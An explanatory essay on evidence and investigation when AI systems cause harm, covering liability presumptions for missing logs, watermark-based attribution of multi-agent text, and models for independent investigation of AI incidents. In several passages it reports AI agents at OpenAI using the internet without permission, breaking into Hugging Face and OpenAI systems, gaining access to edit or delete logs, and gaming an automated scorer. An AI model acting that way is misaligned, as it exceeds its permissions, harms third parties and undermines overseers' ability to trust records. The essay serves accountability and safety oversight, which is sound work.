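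Britain's Post Office scandal shows that missing records can contribute to wrongful convictions, even with conventional software. From 1999, sub-postmasters, who ran local branches, had to use an accounting system called Horizon, built by Fujitsu. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office made sub-postmasters cover the shortfalls and prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters. Fujitsu held the detailed transaction data, which the Post Office often failed to obtain or disclose. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, which the defendants had no means of finding. In 2019 the High Court found that faults in Horizon could cause false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could alter a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and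 Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, which applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026, the presumption instead favours the claimant. Suppose a family buys an AI assistant to tidy their computer, and fifteen years of photographs disappear. If the manufacturer doesn't comply with a court order to disclose evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The family still has to prove that they lost the photographs and that the defect caused the loss, but the court also presumes causation if such a defect typically causes that kind of damage. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption with evidence.

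The outcome is less clear if the manufacturer has already deleted the logs. The duty covers evidence "at its disposal", and a company that erased everything on its normal schedule could argue that it has nothing left to disclose. The family would then need another way to establish its case, such as the rule that a court must presume a defect, or its causal role, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the family can show that the defect or the causal link is likely.

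Missing logs can support the claim. A product that breaches mandatory safety rules is presumed defective if those rules exist to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. According to the directive's preamble, this includes products that lack legally required logging functions. For AI, the presumption may have little effect at first, since the AI Act's main logging duty has been delayed until December 2027 or later. It is still the directive's most useful idea for cases like these, because it penalises a manufacturer for never creating the record.

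American federal courts punish only the loss of evidence that once existed. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party should have preserved electronic information for a lawsuit, failed to take reasonable steps and lost it.

| What the court finds | What it can do under Rule 37(e) |
|---|---|
| The party deleted the information before it had reason to expect a lawsuit | Nothing |
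| The party took reasonable steps but lost it anyway | Nothing |
| The other side can get the same information elsewhere | Nothing |
| The loss was avoidable and harms the other side | Order whatever is needed to cure the harm, and no more |
| The party meant to deprive the other side of the information | Presume that it was unfavourable, tell the jury to do so, or decide the whole case against that party |

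Suppose a rejected applicant's lawyer writes to an American employer on 1 March, threatening to sue over its AI hiring system. The system deletes transcripts after 30 days, and nobody turns this off until June, though the employer should have done so in March. If the AI supplier has copies, the applicant can get them there, and the rule on lost evidence provides no remedy. If there are no copies, the judge might let the applicant tell the jury about the deletion. The judge could presume that the transcripts were damaging only after finding that the employer let them be deleted to keep them from her, and even gross carelessness would not be enough.

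The high threshold protects companies from ruin over an honest mistake, which is fair. However, the rule can penalize an employer for losing records but not for never creating them, so a cautious lawyer could reasonably advise a client to log less. Only a duty to create records, like the one in SB 524, removes that incentive.

Smaller forums can be quicker to count missing evidence against an organisation. The Canadian tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* inferred that the evidence the airline hadn't supplied would not have helped it. Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, settles disputes between social media platforms and their users under the EU's Digital Services Act. It goes further than the tribunal did, because it can issue a default decision in the user's favour if a platform doesn't supply the content or information needed to judge a dispute. Its cases mostly concern removed posts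 and suspended accounts, and are not specific to generative AI.

A default decision gives the platform a reason to answer and spares the user from proving what was in a post that only the platform can still see. It is crude, though, since some users who win by default presumably did break the rules. Another weakness is that these decisions are not binding. But this makes the risk of mistakes easier to accept, because a platform can still refuse to restore something dangerous.

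The same rule would be too blunt for the rent scheme because it would award public money to people who earn £98,800. A milder rule would work well. If the council can't produce the record of a refusal within a few weeks, it should have to decide the claim again from the original documents, with a person doing the calculation. The woman with the payslip would then win and the high earner would lose again, without either having to prove what an AI system did in a run whose record is missing.

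### Recovering authorship from the text alone

Sometimes a finished text survives but all the logs of how it was produced are gone. Nian and colleagues tested a method for this situation, called implicit execution tracing. It hides signals in agents' wording so that someone with the right keys can work out which agent wrote each passage.

In a simplified version, each agent has a secret key that divides the vocabulary into two halves, and the agent slightly favours words from one half. In 200 words of unmarked text, about 100 would come from that half by chance. If a passage has 130, the agent with that key almost certainly wrote it, because fewer than one unmarked passage in 10,000 would score so high. A single sentence is much harder to attribute. Thirteen favoured words out of 20 is the same proportion, but about 13 per cent of unmarked sentences of that length would have at least that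 many by chance.

The researchers arranged the agents in a chain, in a star around one coordinator, or in a tree. The method assigned most of the text to the right agent and found roughly where each agent's passage began and ended. The boundary score is the number of words shared by the true and recovered passages, divided by the number of words the two cover together. If an agent wrote words 1 to 100 and the method picks out words 11 to 110, the score is 90 ÷ 110, or 0.82. The method's scores were between 0.81 and 0.84, so errors of about that size were typical. It recovered the order of the agents' passages more accurately, with a similarity of 0.91 to 0.95.

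The order of passages in a document doesn't show the order in which the agents exchanged messages. If a coordinator rejected two drafts and accepted a third, only the third appears in the final text, and the method can't recover the rejected drafts or who asked for them.

Labels that identify agents often disappear when someone copies a text into an email or ticketing system. Without them, the method's score of less than 25 per cent seems weak, since picking one of four agents at random would be right 25 per cent of the time, and one of six, 17 per cent. The other methods scored about 4 per cent or less, so far below guessing that the measure is probably stricter than a simple choice between agents. Even so, such a result is not enough to justify disciplining an employee or blaming a supplier.

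Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the method has a narrow purpose. It can help to assign responsibility and, to some extent, to find where one agent's work ended, but it can't show whether the agents followed the rules or repair an altered record. The developer must also build the signal into the model's output beforehand, and someone must keep the keys, so an organisation that never planned for missing logs won't be able to use the method.

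The method would be nearly useless for the rent claim. It might show that the letter-drafting agent wrote "above the limit", but the error was in a calculation, and the wording would not reveal the 52. The method suits a police report better, because the missing fact there is who wrote which sentence. A signal in Draft One's output might still be detectable in long passages that the officer didn't edit. But the experiments distinguished AI agents from one another, not software from a human editor, and the sentence about the driver's admission has only six words.

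## Who gets to investigate, and on what terms?

Even when records survive, they usually belong to the organisation under investigation, and outsiders can read them only if it agrees or the law requires it to share them.

An outsider can't ask for a transcript without knowing it exists, so the owner's choice of search terms can determine what an inquiry finds. OpenAI's first selections for METR contained only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. The owner also has the model, the computers to run it on and the employees who remember why they closed an alert. It may have good reasons to withhold some of this, since transcripts can contain customers' data, stolen passwords or trade secrets, but an outsider can't judge those reasons without seeing the material.

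Investigators work under four main arrangements, which differ most in what happens when the company says no.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the questions | Who can hold back findings | If the company refuses access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review | The company | The company | Nobody outside may know |
| Invited outsiders | Both sides, by agreement | The company, through redactions or sometimes a veto | The outsiders can say so or leave |
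| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators, within an agreed area | The company, at least for confidential material | The evaluators can say so, but the company can end the arrangement |
| Public authority with legal powers | The authority | The authority, within secrecy laws | It can seek a court order or a penalty |

Councils in England already answer to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, which has the same powers as the High Court to require them to produce documents and witnesses. It could obtain the record of run 2207 even if the council objected, although it normally doesn't investigate a case if the claimant can appeal to a tribunal.

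Hugging Face could turn only to the police. It contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Police can seize records, but they are looking for a crime and rarely publish accounts that would help other companies avoid the same failure.

### OpenAI's own review

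An internal team can start at once and read everything. Of the two reports published on 26 August, only OpenAI's covers the whole incident, from the agents' first improvised messages to their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. In it, OpenAI also admits that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The admission is fairly credible because it doesn't flatter the company.

But readers have to trust the company about what it left out. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the 37-page report omits the exact prompt the agents received. It also contains no code and none of the agents' real messages, some of which OpenAI's staff had shown at a conference three weeks earlier. Hugging Face's shorter report included lines of code and evidence from its systems.

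A company can also decide not to publish anything. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public*, argues that the world knows about OpenAI's internal failures only because its agents happened to attack another company. This argument is persuasive about OpenAI, whose staff had seen in May that agents were using the internet without permission. It applies less to Anthropic, which disclosed break-ins that the victims hadn't noticed, though it began searching for them only after OpenAI's admission.

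### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour, and they agreed on the terms on 29 July. OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides settled on seven questions. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment and any collaboration. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the ExploitGym test had contributed to the misbehaviour. That question was reasonable, but it was also the one most likely to place part of the cause outside the company.

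The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage and the quality of the company's own investigation. It also excluded whether the incident was part of a wider pattern and how the behaviour had arisen in training.

METR had published a list of what a thorough independent investigation would need only days before, so it is possible to compare the two.

| What METR said investigators need | What it got at OpenAI |
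|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model that made up about 95 per cent of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the original test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 to 13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
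| Retraining without parts of the data, for the deepest inquiries | Outside the agreed scope |

METR took no fee, but OpenAI provided the roughly $400,000 in API credits that paid for the AI readers. OpenAI also controlled how fast the readers could work, raising the limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. Credits are less of a temptation than a fee because METR can't pay salaries with them, but few nonprofits could afford to repeat the analysis without them.

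The plan was for one two-day visit. On 3 August, METR proposed that OpenAI provide broader data, but said it was willing to publish without them if it could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to have METR publish without the extra data because collecting everything would take much longer. In its next draft, METR warned that its transcripts contained only a minority of the activity. OpenAI confirmed this with a larger sample and invited the team back to read a much fuller set.

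METR is grateful for this openness, and OpenAI's staff deserve some of the credit. The sequence of events also suggests that investigators' right to publish the limitations of their work is very valuable, because a company that knows they will report having seen a third of the evidence has a reason to produce the rest.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but METR could always describe the general terms of its work and state at the top of the report whether important material was missing. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of these quotes in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed details of how METR had estimated the activity lost when agents' computing environments reset, so readers can't check that estimate.

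The choice of dates also weakened the evidence, though less obviously. OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained enough control of its systems to edit or delete messages. METR thinks tampering was unlikely but couldn't check, because it had no transcripts from those last days.

Critics object that an investigation on these terms isn't independent. OpenAI could edit the result and need not invite the same people next time, and with only six days, the three investigators had to rely on one of the models involved in the attack. METR partly concedes the point about incentives in a footnote to its report. It says the team knew that "we might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in", and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but METR stands by its conclusions.

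The critics describe the terms of METR's investigation accurately, but the report was still useful. In it, METR disagreed with OpenAI about why the agents attacked and disclosed the weaknesses in its data. Readers can reasonably rely on the report for what the agents did on the message board between 7 and 13 July. It offers almost no evidence about whether OpenAI should have prevented the attack, because nobody asked METR to investigate that question.

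### Evaluators inside the company

Invited investigators arrive after the damage is done. The nonprofit Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders who test only the finished version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

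Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised something similar in September 2026. He said the evaluators' role would include reporting incidents, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge on 12 September.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun work with "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's publications. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture,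 get less access and weaker rights to publish.

Oddly, Anthropic has so far redacted more under the new terms than under the earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to block publication of an earlier review or redact any part of it, but removed nothing. The first report under the new terms was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), about how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic left the main conclusions alone but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help competitors.

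The difference probably comes from access. The earlier reviewers read only Anthropic's internal risk report, while the embedded team saw material that any rival would want. Deeper access makes evaluators better informed, but the public may still have to trust their conclusions. METR did publish a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

OpenAI admitted four organisations in November (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Under the terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine their developer's controls and whether anyone could detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and Transluce will review the company's alignment tests for six weeks. Goodfire will study what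 happens inside the models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication, but it can't ask Apollo Research to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that her team had switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo could report this if OpenAI confirmed it or if the monitor's log had a gap for that week. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal. Good logs therefore help evaluators publish findings that OpenAI won't confirm.

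Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's conditions with unusual openness. OpenAI pays for the computing but not for Transluce's work, approves the staff and decides on each request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

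That restriction would have ruined an account of the Hugging Face attack, because an internal research model was responsible for most of it. METR's terms in August were less restrictive on this point.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. OpenAI answers that evaluators can ask for more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Transluce says its own access is not "employee-like". Altman's pledge therefore remains unfulfilled, though the programme may still produce useful work.

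Even with full access, embedded evaluators wouldn't be equivalent to bank supervisors. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to the people it assesses, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. More funding can help with staffing, but it wouldn't stop Anthropic from revoking that authority. A bank can't revoke its supervisor's access when it dislikes the findings, because that access is required by law.

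### What companies must report

Public authorities can investigate only the incidents they know about, and several laws now require companies to report serious ones. Few of these laws cover the underlying records in much detail.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Underlying records |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Developers of high-risk systems, to national regulators | 15 days at most, 10 for a death, 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The developer must tell the regulator before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause |
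| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the AI Office | Without undue delay, or 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | Companies that signed the code keep relevant documentation for at least five years |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | A short description of the incident, with no specific duty to keep or hand over logs |
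| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers of frontier models, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | A summary, not the logs themselves |

The 2026 amendments did not postpone the chapter of the AI Act that contains Article 73 and the right to an explanation. How far either provision reaches today is debatable, because the rules that define high-risk systems don't apply yet. The amendments did postpone the duty to give regulators a system's logs on request.

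The article's rule about altering a system is the best idea in the table. Engineers naturally want to fix the software right after an accident, but if they don't keep the old version, nobody can re-run it. A similar rule requiring companies to stop deleting logs as soon as they suspect a reportable incident would be just as useful.

The definition of a serious incident matters more than the reporting deadlines. In the EU, a serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. If the council were in the EU, a multiplication error in one rent claim would probably not qualify, but a system that refused people with foreign names more often than other people probably would.

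California's definition leaves out much of what happened in 2026. Most of its categories require death, injury or a catastrophe that could kill more than 50 people or cause a billion dollars in damage. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke this, and only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody died in the Hugging Face attack, it happened during a hacking test, and METR found that the agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer. OpenAI could plausibly have argued that it did not have to report the attack.

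If the attack did qualify, OpenAI, which discovered it on 20 July, would have had until 4 August to report it under California's rule. New York's rule, had it been in force, would have required a report by 23 July. OpenAI publicly admitted its part on 21 July, before either deadline. Outsiders would have learned little more from the official report, because California exempts these reports from its public records law and publishes only anonymised summaries.

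The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic signed in 2026, is a pledge rather than a law. Anthropic says the companies promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The pledge may explain part of OpenAI's programme, but it doesn't entitle Hugging Face or anyone else to an attacker's transcripts.

### An accident investigation board for AI

Aviation has a stronger arrangement. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a federal agency, separate from the regulator that writes the safety rules. An airline must notify the NTSB of an accident immediately and preserve the wreckage, recorders and relevant records until the board takes custody of them or releases them. The board can subpoena evidence and decides which questions to ask. It can't fine anyone or change a rule, so it publishes its findings and recommends improvements.

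The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a similar National Algorithms Safety Board in 2016. If such a board had investigated the Hugging Face attack, it could have copied both companies' records in July, chosen to examine the period from April to the last intrusion, and asked why nobody stopped the test after the June alert. It could also have required OpenAI to keep the research model available for re-runs under secure conditions.

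Such a board would still depend on the companies. The NTSB lets manufacturers and airlines take part in its investigations because they understand their own machines, but the RAND Corporation warned in a 1999 study that this creates conflicts of interest when those firms expect to be sued. The problem would be worse for AI, because few people outside the leading developers know how to read millions of tokens of agents' work, and many of those who do are former or future employees. The board would also need its own computing budget and AI models from more than one developer to read the records.

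An AI agent can break into a system without leaving visible damage, whereas aircraft accidents are hard to hide. A board that waited for companies to report would miss incidents they had failed to notice or decided not to count. To find those incidents, the board would need the power to inspect a sample of stored runs without needing an accident to justify the inspection, which is closer to what a bank supervisor does.

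In 2022 the United States set up a board for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board. It had members from government and industry but no power to subpoena evidence. In 2024 it published a severe report on a break-in at Microsoft, where hackers had used a stolen digital key to read US officials' email. Microsoft had published a theory of how the hackers got the key, and corrected it only after the board repeatedly asked about it. Nobody could establish how the key was stolen, partly because Microsoft no longer had the relevant logs. In January 2025 the government dismissed the board's members while they were investigating another large attack.

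The Microsoft case is good evidence that public investigators can expose errors that a company would otherwise leave alone. It also shows that an AI board would need, from the start, a duty on companies to keep logs and a legal basis that a new administration can't remove with a letter. For the rent claim, an ombudsman who can order a search for every case where a monthly payslip was multiplied by 52 would do more good than a national accident board, which would be far too elaborate for a case like this.

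### Learning or blame

The NTSB investigates to prevent accidents rather than to assign blame, as the international rules for accident investigation require. This separation matters because investigators need people to explain their actions, and people who expect to be sacked or sued for their answers will consult a lawyer before giving them. OpenAI's records, for example, show that on-call staff advised against stopping the test in June. They may not show whether those employees were careless, had seen fifty false alarms that week or thought they lacked the authority to stop the test. Each possibility calls for a different remedy, and only the employees can say which is true.

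Since 1976, pilots, controllers and others in American aviation have been able to report mistakes confidentially to a system that NASA runs. The regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. People have sent in more than two million reports, so the system clearly gets information that would otherwise be hard to obtain. It's harder to tell how many would have stayed silent without the protection.

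METR raises the same concern about companies in a footnote. A developer that suffers for inviting investigators may not invite them again. This is a good argument for treating volunteers gently, and an even better one for making investigations compulsory, since companies would then need no incentive to take part.

Injured people have reason to worry about confidentiality. Suppose an AI agent steals a clinic's patient files. If everything the developer gives the board becomes secret, the patients may know that the board has found the cause but be unable to use its evidence in court. A company could even hand over its most damaging documents early to prevent the patients from using them.

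Laws on investigations usually protect statements and analysis but not original records. A 2005 American law on patient safety lets hospitals discuss mistakes confidentially with specialist organisations, but the patient's medical record gets no such protection. In aviation, American courts can't admit the NTSB's report on an accident in a claim for damages, though lawyers can generally use its investigators' factual reports. Cockpit voice recordings are an exception. A judge listens to the recording in private and releases it to the parties only if they need it for a fair trial.

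England has done more to help claimants. In *Rogers v Hoyle* (2014), a family sued a pilot after a passenger died in the crash of a vintage biplane. The Court of Appeal allowed the family to rely on the official accident report and left the trial judge to decide how much weight it deserved. This spares families from having to prove everything again. Investigators feared that witnesses would become less open with them, but the court did not think this concern justified excluding the report.

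The American compromise would work better for AI than for aircraft. Pilots might speak less freely if anything they said in the cockpit could be used in court, but an AI agent has no career to protect, so its transcripts don't need legal privilege to encourage candour. An AI investigation board could treat transcripts, logs and model versions like wreckage, which can be used as evidence in any later lawsuit, and keep only what employees say in interviews confidential. It would still have to remove other people's personal data and details that would help attackers.

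Even then, claimants would lose evidence. An engineer's private admission that she ignored a warning might be the best proof of negligence, and without it the clinic's patients would have to pay an expert to reach the same conclusion from the logs. Protecting the engineer from dismissal while leaving her employer liable would reduce the conflict but not remove it, because the employer's lawyers would still advise her to say little.

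Delay is easier to fix. NTSB investigations commonly take a year or more, and a family may have to wait while the board holds the only wreckage. A board can copy digital records in hours, seal one copy and leave another where a court can order its release. The patients' lawyers could then begin work before the board publishes its report.
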